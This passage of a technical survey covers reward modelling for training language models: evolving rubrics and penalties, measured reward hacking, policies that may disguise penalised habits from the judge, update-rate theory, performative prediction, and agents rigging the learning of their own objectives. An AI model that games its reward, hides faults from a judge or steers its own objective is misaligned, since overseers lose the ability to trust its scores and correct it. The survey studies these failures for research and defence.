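In both tasks the unpenalised run scored higher on the reward model and lower on the benchmark. The benchmark scores rose and then fell, as in the gold-model experiments of 2022.

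Comparing the runs at step 200 favours the penalties, because a team watching the benchmark could have stopped the unpenalised run at its best checkpoint. Against that checkpoint, the penalised model's final advantage shrinks from 0.43 to 0.11 in counselling and from 5.7 to 1.6 in fiction. Both penalised runs also finished somewhat below their best scores. Some of that drop is probably chance, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, but Dynalize may have slowed the decline without stopping it.

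MindEval averages five criteria. About half of the late advantage in counselling comes from one of them, which rates whether replies are natural and free of repeated phrases and templates. The penalties describe similar faults. The smallest improvement, 0.19 points, was in clinical accuracy and competence.

Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 both as the proposer, which decided which habits were bad, and as the judge for both benchmarks. They also had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same counselling conversations. The late advantage was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2. A quirk of GLM 5.2's scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, although GLM 5.2 also played the patients in those conversations. The fiction results were not checked with other judges.

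No clinician rated the final replies either. The counselling experiment used clinicians' preferences only to train the reward model, which scored the penalised model slightly lower. Language models might share a taste that psychologists don't have, but the details of what the unpenalised models wrote make it hard to believe that this is the full explanation.

### Habits that spread without penalties

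By the end of training without a penalty, about 60% of counselling replies to new prompts began with "Okay", up from almost none. In fiction, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" does no harm, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that most of the others start the same way.

Dynalize accumulated 20 penalties in counselling and 15 in fiction. The counselling list included stacked questions, menus of options and praise for insights that the patient hadn't expressed. The fiction list included stakes that escalate to a cosmic scale and villains who convert after one short speech. More than 90% of the unpenalised model's counselling replies had at least one listed fault. They averaged over four faults each, compared with fewer than two for the penalised model. When a patient who had failed to catch his irritation in time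 wrote "Kinda took over", the unpenalised model recapped his week and listed three exercises, while the penalised model asked him to describe what had happened.

The proposer had help discovering some of this, because its instructions listed length inflation, stacked questions, formulaic openings and templated structure as typical things to look for.

Habits also spread into the reasoning the model writes before its answer, which the reward model never scores. In the unpenalised fiction run, the share of reasoning traces naming the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Penalties on the answers also suppressed repeated patterns in the reasoning. Baldo and colleagues point out that people use these traces to monitor models, so repetitive reasoning could make monitoring harder.

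Longer conversations didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model could see the earlier ones. The benchmark score still rose and then fell without penalties, but stayed high with them.

Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the reward model once and then dropping the penalties, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell as they optimised against the new model. To repair it, they used answers from training to build about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring answer that triggered no penalty with one that triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

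They describe the faults in this second run as mostly different from those in the first. Some look familiar, including stacked questions and lengthy clinical explanations. Others suggest an overcorrection, since one penalty is for replies such as "Night." that end a conversation with no warmth. This was a single refit with comparisons labelled by penalties, so it is weak evidence about repeated refitting on fresh human judgements. It suggests that a list of known exploits won't by itself make a reward model safe to optimise.

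The experiments don't show how much it matters that Dynalize's penalties evolve, because Baldo and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed list of the same penalties applied from the first step. A fixed list would be simpler and need less computation.

### Who writes the criteria

EvoRubrics, EvoRS and RACE change the main reward, so the models that write their criteria have more power than Dynalize's proposer. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model revise the entire scoring system. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (RACE; Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the policy write its own criteria.

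| | EvoRubrics | EvoRS | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | A second trainable add-on to the policy's base model | A separate designer | The policy itself, in alternating phases |
| What rewards the writer | Four measures, two of which use human-written rubrics | No training reward; a replay test decides whether to adopt a revision | Separating two answers in the order that the old rubric gave |
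| What stays fixed | The judge and the human-written rubrics | The grading model | The judge |
| Outcome measure | A medical benchmark, scored by the training judge | Writing and role-play, scored by three outside judges | Eight benchmarks with known answers |
| Result | 36.6 against 27.8 for fixed human-written rubrics | Writing 57.0 against 56.5, role-play 65.7 against 60.0, for fixed rubrics written per question | 73.0 against 71.3 for alternating on a fixed schedule |

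**EvoRubrics** updates the writer and the policy at every training step. For each question, the policy produces several answers, the writer produces several rubrics, and the judge scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. The writer's reward gives equal weight to four things: how widely its rubric spreads the answers' scores, how much the rubric's criteria differ from one another, how closely the rubric resembles a human-written one, and how much the policy's answers improve after being revised using the rubric. Ding and colleagues measure that improvement with the human-written rubric.

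On 1,000 difficult cases from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with its own rubrics, the policy with 4 billion parameters scored 22.5% of the available points before training and 36.6% after. With fixed human-written rubrics, it reached only 27.8%. Versions without one or more parts of the writer's reward reached 29.1% to 34.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, and Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once.

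**EvoRS** can change the criteria, how each one is scored and how the scores are combined, because a good criterion can still have almost no effect. If a judge gives one overall score, adding a criterion about unsupported statistics may barely lower the score of an answer that invents them, whereas a separate deduction would lower it more. Every five training steps, its designer diagnoses a fault and proposes several revisions. The system rescores the same recent answers under each revision, and adopts one only if it corrects the fault and preserves useful distinctions between other answers.

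Li and colleagues also checked the results for predefined kinds of reward hacking that they had hidden from the designer. In the writing task, the rate of reward hacking was 7.7% before training, 13.8% and 14.7% after training with two kinds of fixed rubric, and 6.5% after training with EvoRS.

When the designer could change only the criteria, the policy scored 61.2 on role-play, barely above the untrained policy's 60.9 and well below the full system's 65.7. A policy trained with the final scoring system from the start scored 60.6. This second result is good evidence that adapting the scoring during training helps, because the final system already included everything the designer had learned. On the writing task, these differences were under one point.

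**RACE** is designed to avoid rewriting criteria unnecessarily. If eight answers get the same score, the rubric may be too coarse to distinguish them, or the answers may be alike. RACE therefore measures how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. If they differ, it stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to train the model that writes the rubric; otherwise, it skips the group. It switches to training the rubric writer when too many groups have uniformly high scores, and switches back when the rubric writer's progress levels off. Replacing these switches with a fixed schedule lowered the average benchmark score from 73.0 to 71.3.

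The benchmarks in this experiment cover mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. Because they have known answers, they are a more independent measure of the outcome than another language model's opinion. But tasks with known answers don't need a rubric, so these results don't establish that RACE leads to better advice or stories.

### When writer and policy settle for easy criteria

Ding and colleagues warn that a criteria writer and a policy trained from the same base model may reinforce each other's biases. The policy earns reward for meeting the criteria, and the writer earns reward for producing useful ones. If usefulness depends only on how the policy's answers score, both can earn high rewards from criteria that nobody cares about.

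Ding and colleagues also tested a version of EvoRubrics without human-written rubrics. This version still rewards the rubric writer for a spread of scores, but it measures the improvement after revision with the writer's own rubric. Suppose two of four answers end with a summary, and the writer proposes "ends with a summary" as the only criterion. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the widest spread possible. After the policy reads the criterion and revises its answers, all four end with a summary, so the average score rises by 0.5. Now suppose the only criterion is that the answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction that the policy doesn't know about. No answer meets it before or after revision, so the writer gets no reward for spread or improvement, even though this criterion is much more important.

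RACE has a related weakness, because it rewards the writer for separating two stored answers in the same order as the old rubric did. If the old rubric scored the worse answer slightly higher, a new rubric that widens that gap earns a positive reward, and one that corrects the order earns a negative reward.

The tests of EvoRubrics with 4 billion parameters give some idea of how serious this is in practice. Higher is better in every column.

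| Training | HealthBench | Second medical benchmark | General conversation, first turn | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics with human-written rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without them | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without human-written rubrics, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench but fell below its starting point on the other three tests. This decline is consistent with joint drift, but narrow training on medical questions may explain much of it, because fixed human-written rubrics, which could not drift, caused a similar decline.

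Another comparison makes the drift explanation more plausible. In one of the reduced versions, Ding and colleagues froze the writer, so it kept producing criteria but never learned. All the reduced versions, including that one, scored at least 45 on following instructions and at least 7.46 in conversation. Training the writer on its own criteria therefore seems to have hurt general performance more than leaving it untrained. Each version had only one run, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

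The untethered writer's accuracy at judging which of two answers is better rose from 28.8% to 53.8% on safety questions but fell on questions about following instructions. Ding and colleagues attribute this to a drift towards the safety concerns that are prominent in medical training data.

### When a penalised habit changes form

Penalties carry a different risk. A policy may replace the behaviour a penalty describes with an equivalent one that the judge misses. This may have happened in Dynalize's counselling run, where the proposer added penalties for unrequested explanations at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, under names such as "psychoeducation mini-lecture" and "over-explaining technique rationale".

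Perhaps the policy kept finding ways to lecture patients that the previous description didn't cover. Or the check for duplicates may have failed. Then one lecture could trigger several overlapping penalties totaling up to 2.5 points, and the policy would have a strong incentive to avoid any explanation, even a useful one. The published list of penalties isn't enough to tell which happened.

The count of faults per reply can't show whether the model dropped a habit or disguised it either, because the judge that applied the penalties in training also did the counting, and would miss a disguised habit both times. The benchmark scores improved, and they are better evidence because the benchmark's judges worked from different instructions. But those judges are also language models, and could miss a disguised habit for similar reasons.

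### Do the safeguards work?

A common safeguard is to freeze the judge, so that the writer and the policy can't gradually make its scoring more lenient. EvoRubrics, EvoRS and RACE all do this. So does *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate method with a similar name, which also freezes its base rubrics. The main ablations of the first three methods remove other parts of the system, so they don't isolate the effect of freezing the judge.

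The EvoRS experiments show that freezing the judge isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Every method used the same frozen grading model, yet reward hacking in the writing task almost doubled under fixed rubrics. A frozen judge applies whatever criteria it receives, including poor ones, and makes mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes detecting those mistakes by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers, then counting how often the training judge marks a criterion as met when the stronger one doesn't. The paper cautions that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

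**Outside evidence about quality** has better support. EvoRubrics avoided losses with human-written rubrics but not without them, although the version without them changed two parts of the writer's reward at once. Removing any single part did much less damage, so resemblance to human-written rubrics probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Measuring improvement by a standard that the writer can't change may be at least as important.

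Known answers can serve the same purpose in tasks that have them. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) lets a policy write criteria for its own reasoning and rewards it for the fraction that are valid. A criterion's validity depends on how meeting it relates to getting the final answer right, which makes it harder for the policy to earn reward with easy but irrelevant criteria. The method does not help with tasks that lack known answers, such as counselling or fiction.

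A team can also **test each change before adopting it**. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built HarnessRL, which adjusts the training tasks, gives the policy temporary hints and rewrites criteria. It uses separate language model calls to diagnose a fault, propose a change and accept or reject it. When a criterion seems to reward something superficial, the new version must lower the scores of the answers that exploited it by more than random variation in grading would explain.

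They also measured the gap directly, which few of these studies do. Claude Sonnet 5, which never saw the rubrics, ranked groups of eight answers. Two human annotators agreed with its rankings almost as closely as with each other. At the end of training with a fixed rubric, the reward matched Claude's rankings on only 38.4% of answer pairs. It failed to separate 27.6% of the pairs and put 19.8% in the wrong order. With HarnessRL, agreement rose to 48.9%.

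Removing the acceptance test lowered the average score on five unfamiliar benchmarks from 49.8 to 45.9, not far above the 43.9 from a fixed rubric. Four of those benchmarks don't use the training judge. By the end of training without the test, 14.1% of accepted changes to criteria reversed a recent one, compared with 1.6% with the test. The ablation removed the test for all three kinds of change, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from untested changes to the criteria.

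The EvoRS ablation results are less uniform. Removing the comparison between candidate revisions lowered the role-play score by 3.2 points but the writing score by only 0.04. EvoRS's replay test starts from the designer's diagnosis, so a revision could pass by correcting something that wasn't a fault.

Agreement improved under HarnessRL, but 27.2% of pairs still had different rewards whose order did not match the outside ranking. In the same experiments, a method that only rewrote criteria reduced that share from 34.0% to 29.7%, but increased the share of pairs in which both answers scored equally low from 12.0% to 13.3%. Wang and colleagues think stricter criteria had become too hard for the policy to meet.

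**Adversarial writers** look for loopholes in the rubric before the policy can exploit them. In Yang and colleagues' RubricArmor, an attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. If an independent quality judge confirms the flaw, a repairer revises the rubric until the answer no longer gets full marks. A reviewer then checks that the revision has preserved the other criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

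Yang and colleagues tested the hardened rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The full gain required both writing test answers and trying to exploit the rubric. Accuracy was 72.8% when the method wrote test answers without trying to exploit the rubric, and 71.7% when it tried to think of exploits without writing any answers. Policies trained on the hardened rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

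The label "adversarial" has stronger support for RubricArmor than for other methods. Ding and colleagues also call EvoRubrics adversarial, but its rubric writer is rewarded for spreading scores apart, which a trivial criterion can do, and not for exposing bad answers that pass. But RubricArmor uses one language model as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so a flaw that the model can't recognise will survive every round. It also finishes hardening the rubric before training starts, so the rubric won't change if the policy later finds a new loophole.

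## How fast to update

EvoRubrics revises its criteria at every training step, Dynalize does so every five steps, and RubricArmor makes no revisions once training has started. Rarely revising the proxy leaves the optimiser with an outdated target, but revising it constantly makes the target shift with the noise in each batch of feedback.

### A proxy that follows a moving target

An invented model, in which the target is a single number, shows the trade-off. At each step, someone takes a reading of the target and moves the proxy a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reading. The target then moves by $d$. Every reading has a constant bias $b$ and random noise $z_t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $e_t$ is the proxy minus the target, then

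$$e_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,e_t+\alpha\,(b+z_t)-d.$$

In the long run the average error $\bar e$ stops changing, so $\bar e=(1-\alpha)\bar e+\alpha b-d$, which gives $\bar e=b-d/\alpha$. The term $d/\alpha$ is the *lag*, the distance by which the proxy trails the target. The variance $V$ also settles, at the value where $V=(1-\alpha)^2V+\alpha^2\sigma^2$, which gives $V=\alpha\sigma^2/(2-\alpha)$. The mean squared error is $\bar e^2+V$. With $d=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and no bias, the results are:

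| Fraction $\alpha$ | Average error | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | −0.33 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Almost all the error at $\alpha=0.1$ comes from lag, and almost all the error at $\alpha=0.9$ comes from noise. A fixed proxy that starts exact is off by $0.1t$ after $t$ steps. Its squared error is 0.25 at the fifth step and 0.36 at the sixth, so from the sixth step on it exceeds the long-run error for $\alpha=0.3$.

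The best fraction here is about 0.31. Doubling the drift raises it to about 0.46, and doubling the noise lowers it to about 0.20. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) proves a similar result for gradient methods, which can adjust many parameters at once. The squared error shrinks until it reaches a level of

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\mu}+\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mu\eta}\right)^2,$$

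where $\eta$ is the step size, $\Delta$ is how far the best solution moves per step, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around it. Tuning $\eta$ cannot make this level arbitrarily small.

A proxy may also be inaccurate at the start. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) gives a bound with a separate term for this initial error, which shrinks as the step size grows. A team with a poor starting proxy therefore has a reason to update quickly at first and more slowly later. But if the step size $\alpha$ keeps shrinking towards zero while the target moves steadily, the lag $d/\alpha$ grows without limit.

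Faster updating does not correct bias in the feedback. Suppose raters like long answers, so every reading is 0.5 too high. The average error is 0.39 at $\alpha=0.9$ and zero at $\alpha=0.2$, but it is zero only because the lag cancels the bias. If the target stops moving, the lag disappears and the proxy settles 0.5 too high whatever the value of $\alpha$.

### Why the optimiser's speed matters

In this model, the target moves at a fixed rate. In practice, the best proxy often depends on the state the optimiser has reached, so a faster optimiser makes a proxy go out of date sooner.

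Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the losses from optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy grow without limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Unlimited losses are guaranteed for all such proxies exactly when, for every utility level, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. The result does not depend on the agent's optimisation algorithm.

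When people rebuild the proxy from the attributes that currently matter most, they rank each attribute $s_i$ by its *sensitivity*,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

where $U$ is true utility and $C$ measures the use of resources. The new proxy treats the less sensitive attributes as fixed at their current values. As long as the optimiser wastes nothing, any move that raises this proxy also raises true utility, but only within some neighbourhood of the current state. Further away, the sensitivities may have a different order.

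If the optimiser's speed is below $v$ and the human updates the proxy every $\delta$ units of time, the optimiser travels less than $v\delta$ between updates. True utility is certain to rise if every state within that distance lies inside the neighbourhood. Halving the optimiser's speed therefore helps as much as halving the interval. When outcomes take months to arrive, a team that can't get feedback any sooner can slow the optimiser instead.

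In the effort example, the side with less effort is more sensitive. From $m=2$, moving effort towards $m$ improves the work as long as $m$ ends below 8. From $m=4$, it has to end below 6, and from $m=4.9$, below 5.1. The safe distance shrinks as the optimiser approaches the best split, so an update interval that worked well at the start can be too long later.

Suppose the optimiser moves one unit of effort per day. If the analyst checks every two days and makes the more sensitive side the proxy, she finds $m$ at 2, then alternating between 4 and 6. At both 4 and 6 the true value is 4.45, close to the best possible 4.47. If she checks every seven days, she finds $m$ alternating between 2 and 9, where the true value is 4.24 and 4.00. She corrects in the right direction every time, but the optimiser moves too far before her next check.

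### How often to retrain a reward model

The best interval between updates differs across experiments on language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that periodic RLHF helps more as the period gets shorter, but shorter periods also require training new models more often. Its method avoids this by making small updates to the existing reward model and policy as comparisons arrive.

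Ackermann and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise text and found that longer intervals between reward model updates gave better gold scores, both at the end of training and at the same KL divergence. One possible reason is that their training method also learns a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward to expect, which was inaccurate for a while after each update. The tracking model leaves out this possible drawback of frequent updates because its optimiser can use a revised proxy immediately. Shorter intervals looked better early in training, so they may suit a team that can train only briefly.

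Updating the proxy can also be worse than leaving it alone. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a simple method of updating the reward model during training made the model's accuracy fall quickly towards chance, and the policy did worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Adding a procedure to balance the updates made them helpful.

### When updates change their own data

In iterated RLHF, each reward model indirectly shapes the data for the next one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyse this kind of loop for predictive models in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For instance, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

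Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell$ the loss. Repeated retraining chooses

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single point if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where:

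- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. Changing $\theta$ by one unit moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by how far one would have to shift its probability mass on average.
- $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as $\theta$ changes.
- $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as $\theta$ or the data change.

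One round of retraining multiplies the distance between two different models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks every round.

In one of their examples, the outcome is $1+\varepsilon\theta$ when the model predicts $\theta$. With squared error, $\beta=\gamma$, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. Retraining sets $\theta_{t+1}=1+\varepsilon\theta_t$. Starting from zero with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2. With $\varepsilon=1.5$, they are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.13, and grow without limit.

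Moving only part of the way towards each retrained model would slow this growth but not stop it. With $\varepsilon=1.5$, a partial update of size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance from the stable point by $1+0.5\alpha$, which is above 1 for any positive $\alpha$. Partial updates do help when a higher prediction lowers the outcome, because they can prevent overcorrection. Suppose the outcome is $1-1.5\theta$. Starting from $\theta=0$, full retraining gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, and the swings keep widening. Going halfway each time gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406, which converges to 0.4.

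Some loops have no stable point. In another example from the same paper, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. If each update moved the prediction only a tenth of the way to the retrained value, the predictions would eventually stay between 0.45 and 0.55, close to the best prediction of one half.

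Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining in a simulation using data on 18,357 borrowers, who adjusted three of their ten recorded features to look less likely to default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when these adjustments were hard to make but failed to converge when they were easy. The convergence condition is often stricter than necessary. When the researchers took a single gradient step per round instead of retraining fully, the model converged at low sensitivities, even though none of these sensitivities met the condition for that method.

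In the worst case, however, full retraining can fail to converge if any part of its condition is unmet. If the loss has no curvature, for example, retraining can oscillate forever even when the data respond only slightly to the model. Adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters supplies the missing curvature. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that low-regret algorithms, which do nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, can reach a form of stability under weaker conditions.

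A team can also keep improving a model privately before releasing it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares releasing every update with making many updates between releases. Releasing every update generally worked better when the model had little effect on its data, and waiting worked better when the effect was strong. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies the harder case in which outside events also move the stable point. Its guarantee for releasing every update requires steps that shrink roughly as $1/t$ and outside movement that dies away faster than $1/t$, so it does not cover steady drift.

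### A stable point may not be the best one

A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but it may not be *performatively optimal*, because another model might have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $x$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$. With squared error, the stable model has $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

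When $\mu=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $x=1$, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 62.5%, and heads comes up 62.5% of the time. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, but heads comes up only 63.3% of the time. Its forecast is exaggerated, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because the exaggeration makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. The model is optimal only in the sense that it minimises the loss. A bank that minimised prediction error this way might do so partly by making its customers' defaults more certain, which probably nobody wants.

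The distance between stable and optimal models is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when feedback is weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the models can be far apart when feedback is strong, and give conditions under which a team can minimise the performative loss directly.

### Results for reinforcement learning

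In reinforcement learning, the policy may change both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example with two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $p$, the reward is $\tfrac12-\varepsilon p$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon p$ for $b$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and yields 0.5 per step. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, choosing $a$ a quarter of the time yields 0.525 on average, because it raises the reward for $b$. But the reward is then 0.55 for $b$ and only 0.45 for $a$, so retraining switches entirely to $b$, and the average falls back to 0.5.

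To guarantee convergence, they subtract a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of squared visit frequencies, which favours policies that spread their visits over more states and actions. Retraining then converges if

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-q)^4}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ measure how strongly the rewards and the environment's responses depend on the policy, and $q$ is the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards. With ten states, $\varepsilon_r=\varepsilon_p=0.01$ and $q=0.9$, the formula requires a $\lambda$ of about two million. A penalty that large would outweigh most rewards, so the theorem is of little help in choosing $\lambda$.

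In the experiments, one agent steered an actor across a grid, and other agents could override its moves by accepting a penalty. With $\lambda=1$, retraining failed to converge when the other agents responded very sharply to changes in the first agent's policy. When they responded more gently, it converged once $\lambda$ was large enough. When the first agent took gradient steps instead of retraining fully, small steps converged and large ones diverged. Collecting more data per round brought the policy closer to the stable point.

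*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence results to a standard model of problems with very many states. But retraining may still converge to a poor policy. In a simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy chooses it. A policy that chooses uniformly among four actions gets a reward of 0.25 per step, while always choosing the same action would get 1. Under the uniform policy, all the actions have the same reward, so retraining never changes it. The paper's own algorithm, which accounts for the policy's effect on the environment, did not get stuck there.

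Environments may also take time to adjust, for example when people learn gradually how a new system behaves. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) proves convergence results for this case, both for retraining every round and for waiting several rounds between retrainings. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) adapts the waiting method to reinforcement learning. When the environment depends heavily on its previous state, waiting can make the paper's bound on the number of retrainings about 20 times lower, although each retraining then takes several rounds. The paper also proposes combining the data from all the rounds in which a policy was in place. In simulations, this converged significantly faster than either retraining every round or waiting and using only the latest data.

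None of these guarantees applies directly to a large language model, because a small change in its reward model may greatly change its behaviour.

### Signs of updating too slowly or too fast

A team can judge whether it is updating fast enough from the *surprise* at each update, which is the new reading minus the current proxy. In the tracking model, surprises average $d/\alpha$, the size of the lag. Bias in the readings cancels out because, in the long run, it shifts the proxy by the same amount. Surprises that keep having the same sign therefore suggest that the updates are too slow.

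Fast updates tend to reverse each other. Once their average is subtracted, consecutive surprises have a correlation of $-\alpha/2$, which is −0.05 at $\alpha=0.1$ and −0.45 at $\alpha=0.9$. If a high reading pulls the proxy up too far, the next reading will probably pull it back down.

| What the team sees | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh ratings keep correcting the proxy in the same direction | Too slow | Larger or more frequent updates |
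| The proxy predicts ratings well after each refit but badly by the next one | Too slow | Less optimisation between refits |
| The outcome measure peaks and falls before each revision arrives | Too slow | Stop earlier, or tie the policy more tightly to its starting point |
| Refitting on two random halves of the feedback gives very different proxies | Too fast for the amount of data | More feedback per update |
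| Revisions repeatedly undo each other | Too fast | Smaller updates, or a test before adopting each one |
| Training hasn't settled on one proxy when the next arrives | Too fast | Longer intervals |

Reversals can also come from overcorrection. In the tests of reward repair, for example, some methods' performance oscillated between rounds of feedback. Collecting more feedback per update should reduce reversals caused by noise, but it won't remove those caused by the optimiser's response. Holding the proxy and the policy fixed for several rounds helps separate the other causes. If the readings keep changing steadily, something outside the loop is probably changing. If they change for a while and then settle, the environment was probably still adjusting to the last update, and the team should wait longer before the next one.

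If surprises average close to zero but an independent outcome measure still differs from the proxy, the feedback is probably biased. The team needs a different source of feedback, because changing how fast the proxy updates won't help.

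## When the optimiser can change its own objective

Feedback can be biased because the optimiser has influenced the people who give it. An agent that plans ahead might push the data in a direction it chooses, unlike the retraining loops of performative prediction. If its actions affect its later objective, it may get more reward by steering towards an easy objective than by pursuing a hard one. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) described an agent as selecting its future values when it updates its values from what it observes.

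### A child choosing a career

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who can't decide between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent which career to value and permanently adopts the answer. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child gets a reward of 10 after adopting the banker's goal but only 1 after adopting the doctor's. The child's best move depends on what the parents might say.

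Suppose the parents always agree, with an even chance that both say banker or both say doctor. The child expects 5.5 on average whichever parent it asks, and can't improve on that because the answer reveals a fact that was true before the child asked.

Now suppose the child knows for certain that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor. Asking the mother yields 10 and asking the father yields 1. The child appears to be learning its goal, but it chooses the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

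In another kind of family, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The average is again 5.5 whoever the child asks. But in half of these families the parents disagree, so the choice of parent determines the career, although the child can't tell in advance which parent will give which answer.

Armstrong and colleagues turn these differences into definitions. Let $h$ be the complete record of an agent's actions and observations, and let $P(R\mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after that record. The average learned reward function is $e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$. A process is *unriggable* if, from any partial record $h_m$ onwards,

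$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\,e(h)\quad\text{is the same for every policy }\pi.$$

In words, the agent's behaviour can't change what it should expect to learn. A process that fails this condition is *riggable*. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the record serves only as evidence about $\mu$:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

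When the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because $\mu$ is their shared opinion. When they are certain to disagree, it is riggable. When their answers are independent, it is unriggable, because asking either parent gives an even mix of the two goals, but it can still be influenced. For example, if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child becomes certain that the right career is whichever one the chosen parent names, and no single fact about that family could justify both conclusions.

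The child follows the same rule every time, and only its beliefs about the parents differ. So the update rule alone doesn't show whether a learning process is riggable.

### Why unriggable isn't enough

An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process, as Armstrong and colleagues show with an example from chess. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the agent is equally likely to end up with a reward for white winning or for black winning, so the process is unriggable. The agent still expects more reward if it swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Unriggability depends only on how often each reward function comes up, not on whether it comes up when the agent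 is playing the matching side.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every record, and therefore the same best policies. Constructing it may require enlarging the set of possible environments, but this doesn't change the predictions about what the agent will observe.

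The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because it also applies to the chess example, so some uninfluenceable process also makes deliberate losing the best policy. The facts that such a process learns about can be very odd. For the family with independent answers, if both parents would say banker, the right reward under the matching process is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which nobody in the family meant. Uninfluenceability stops an agent from steering what it learns, but someone still has to make sure that it is learning about what people want.

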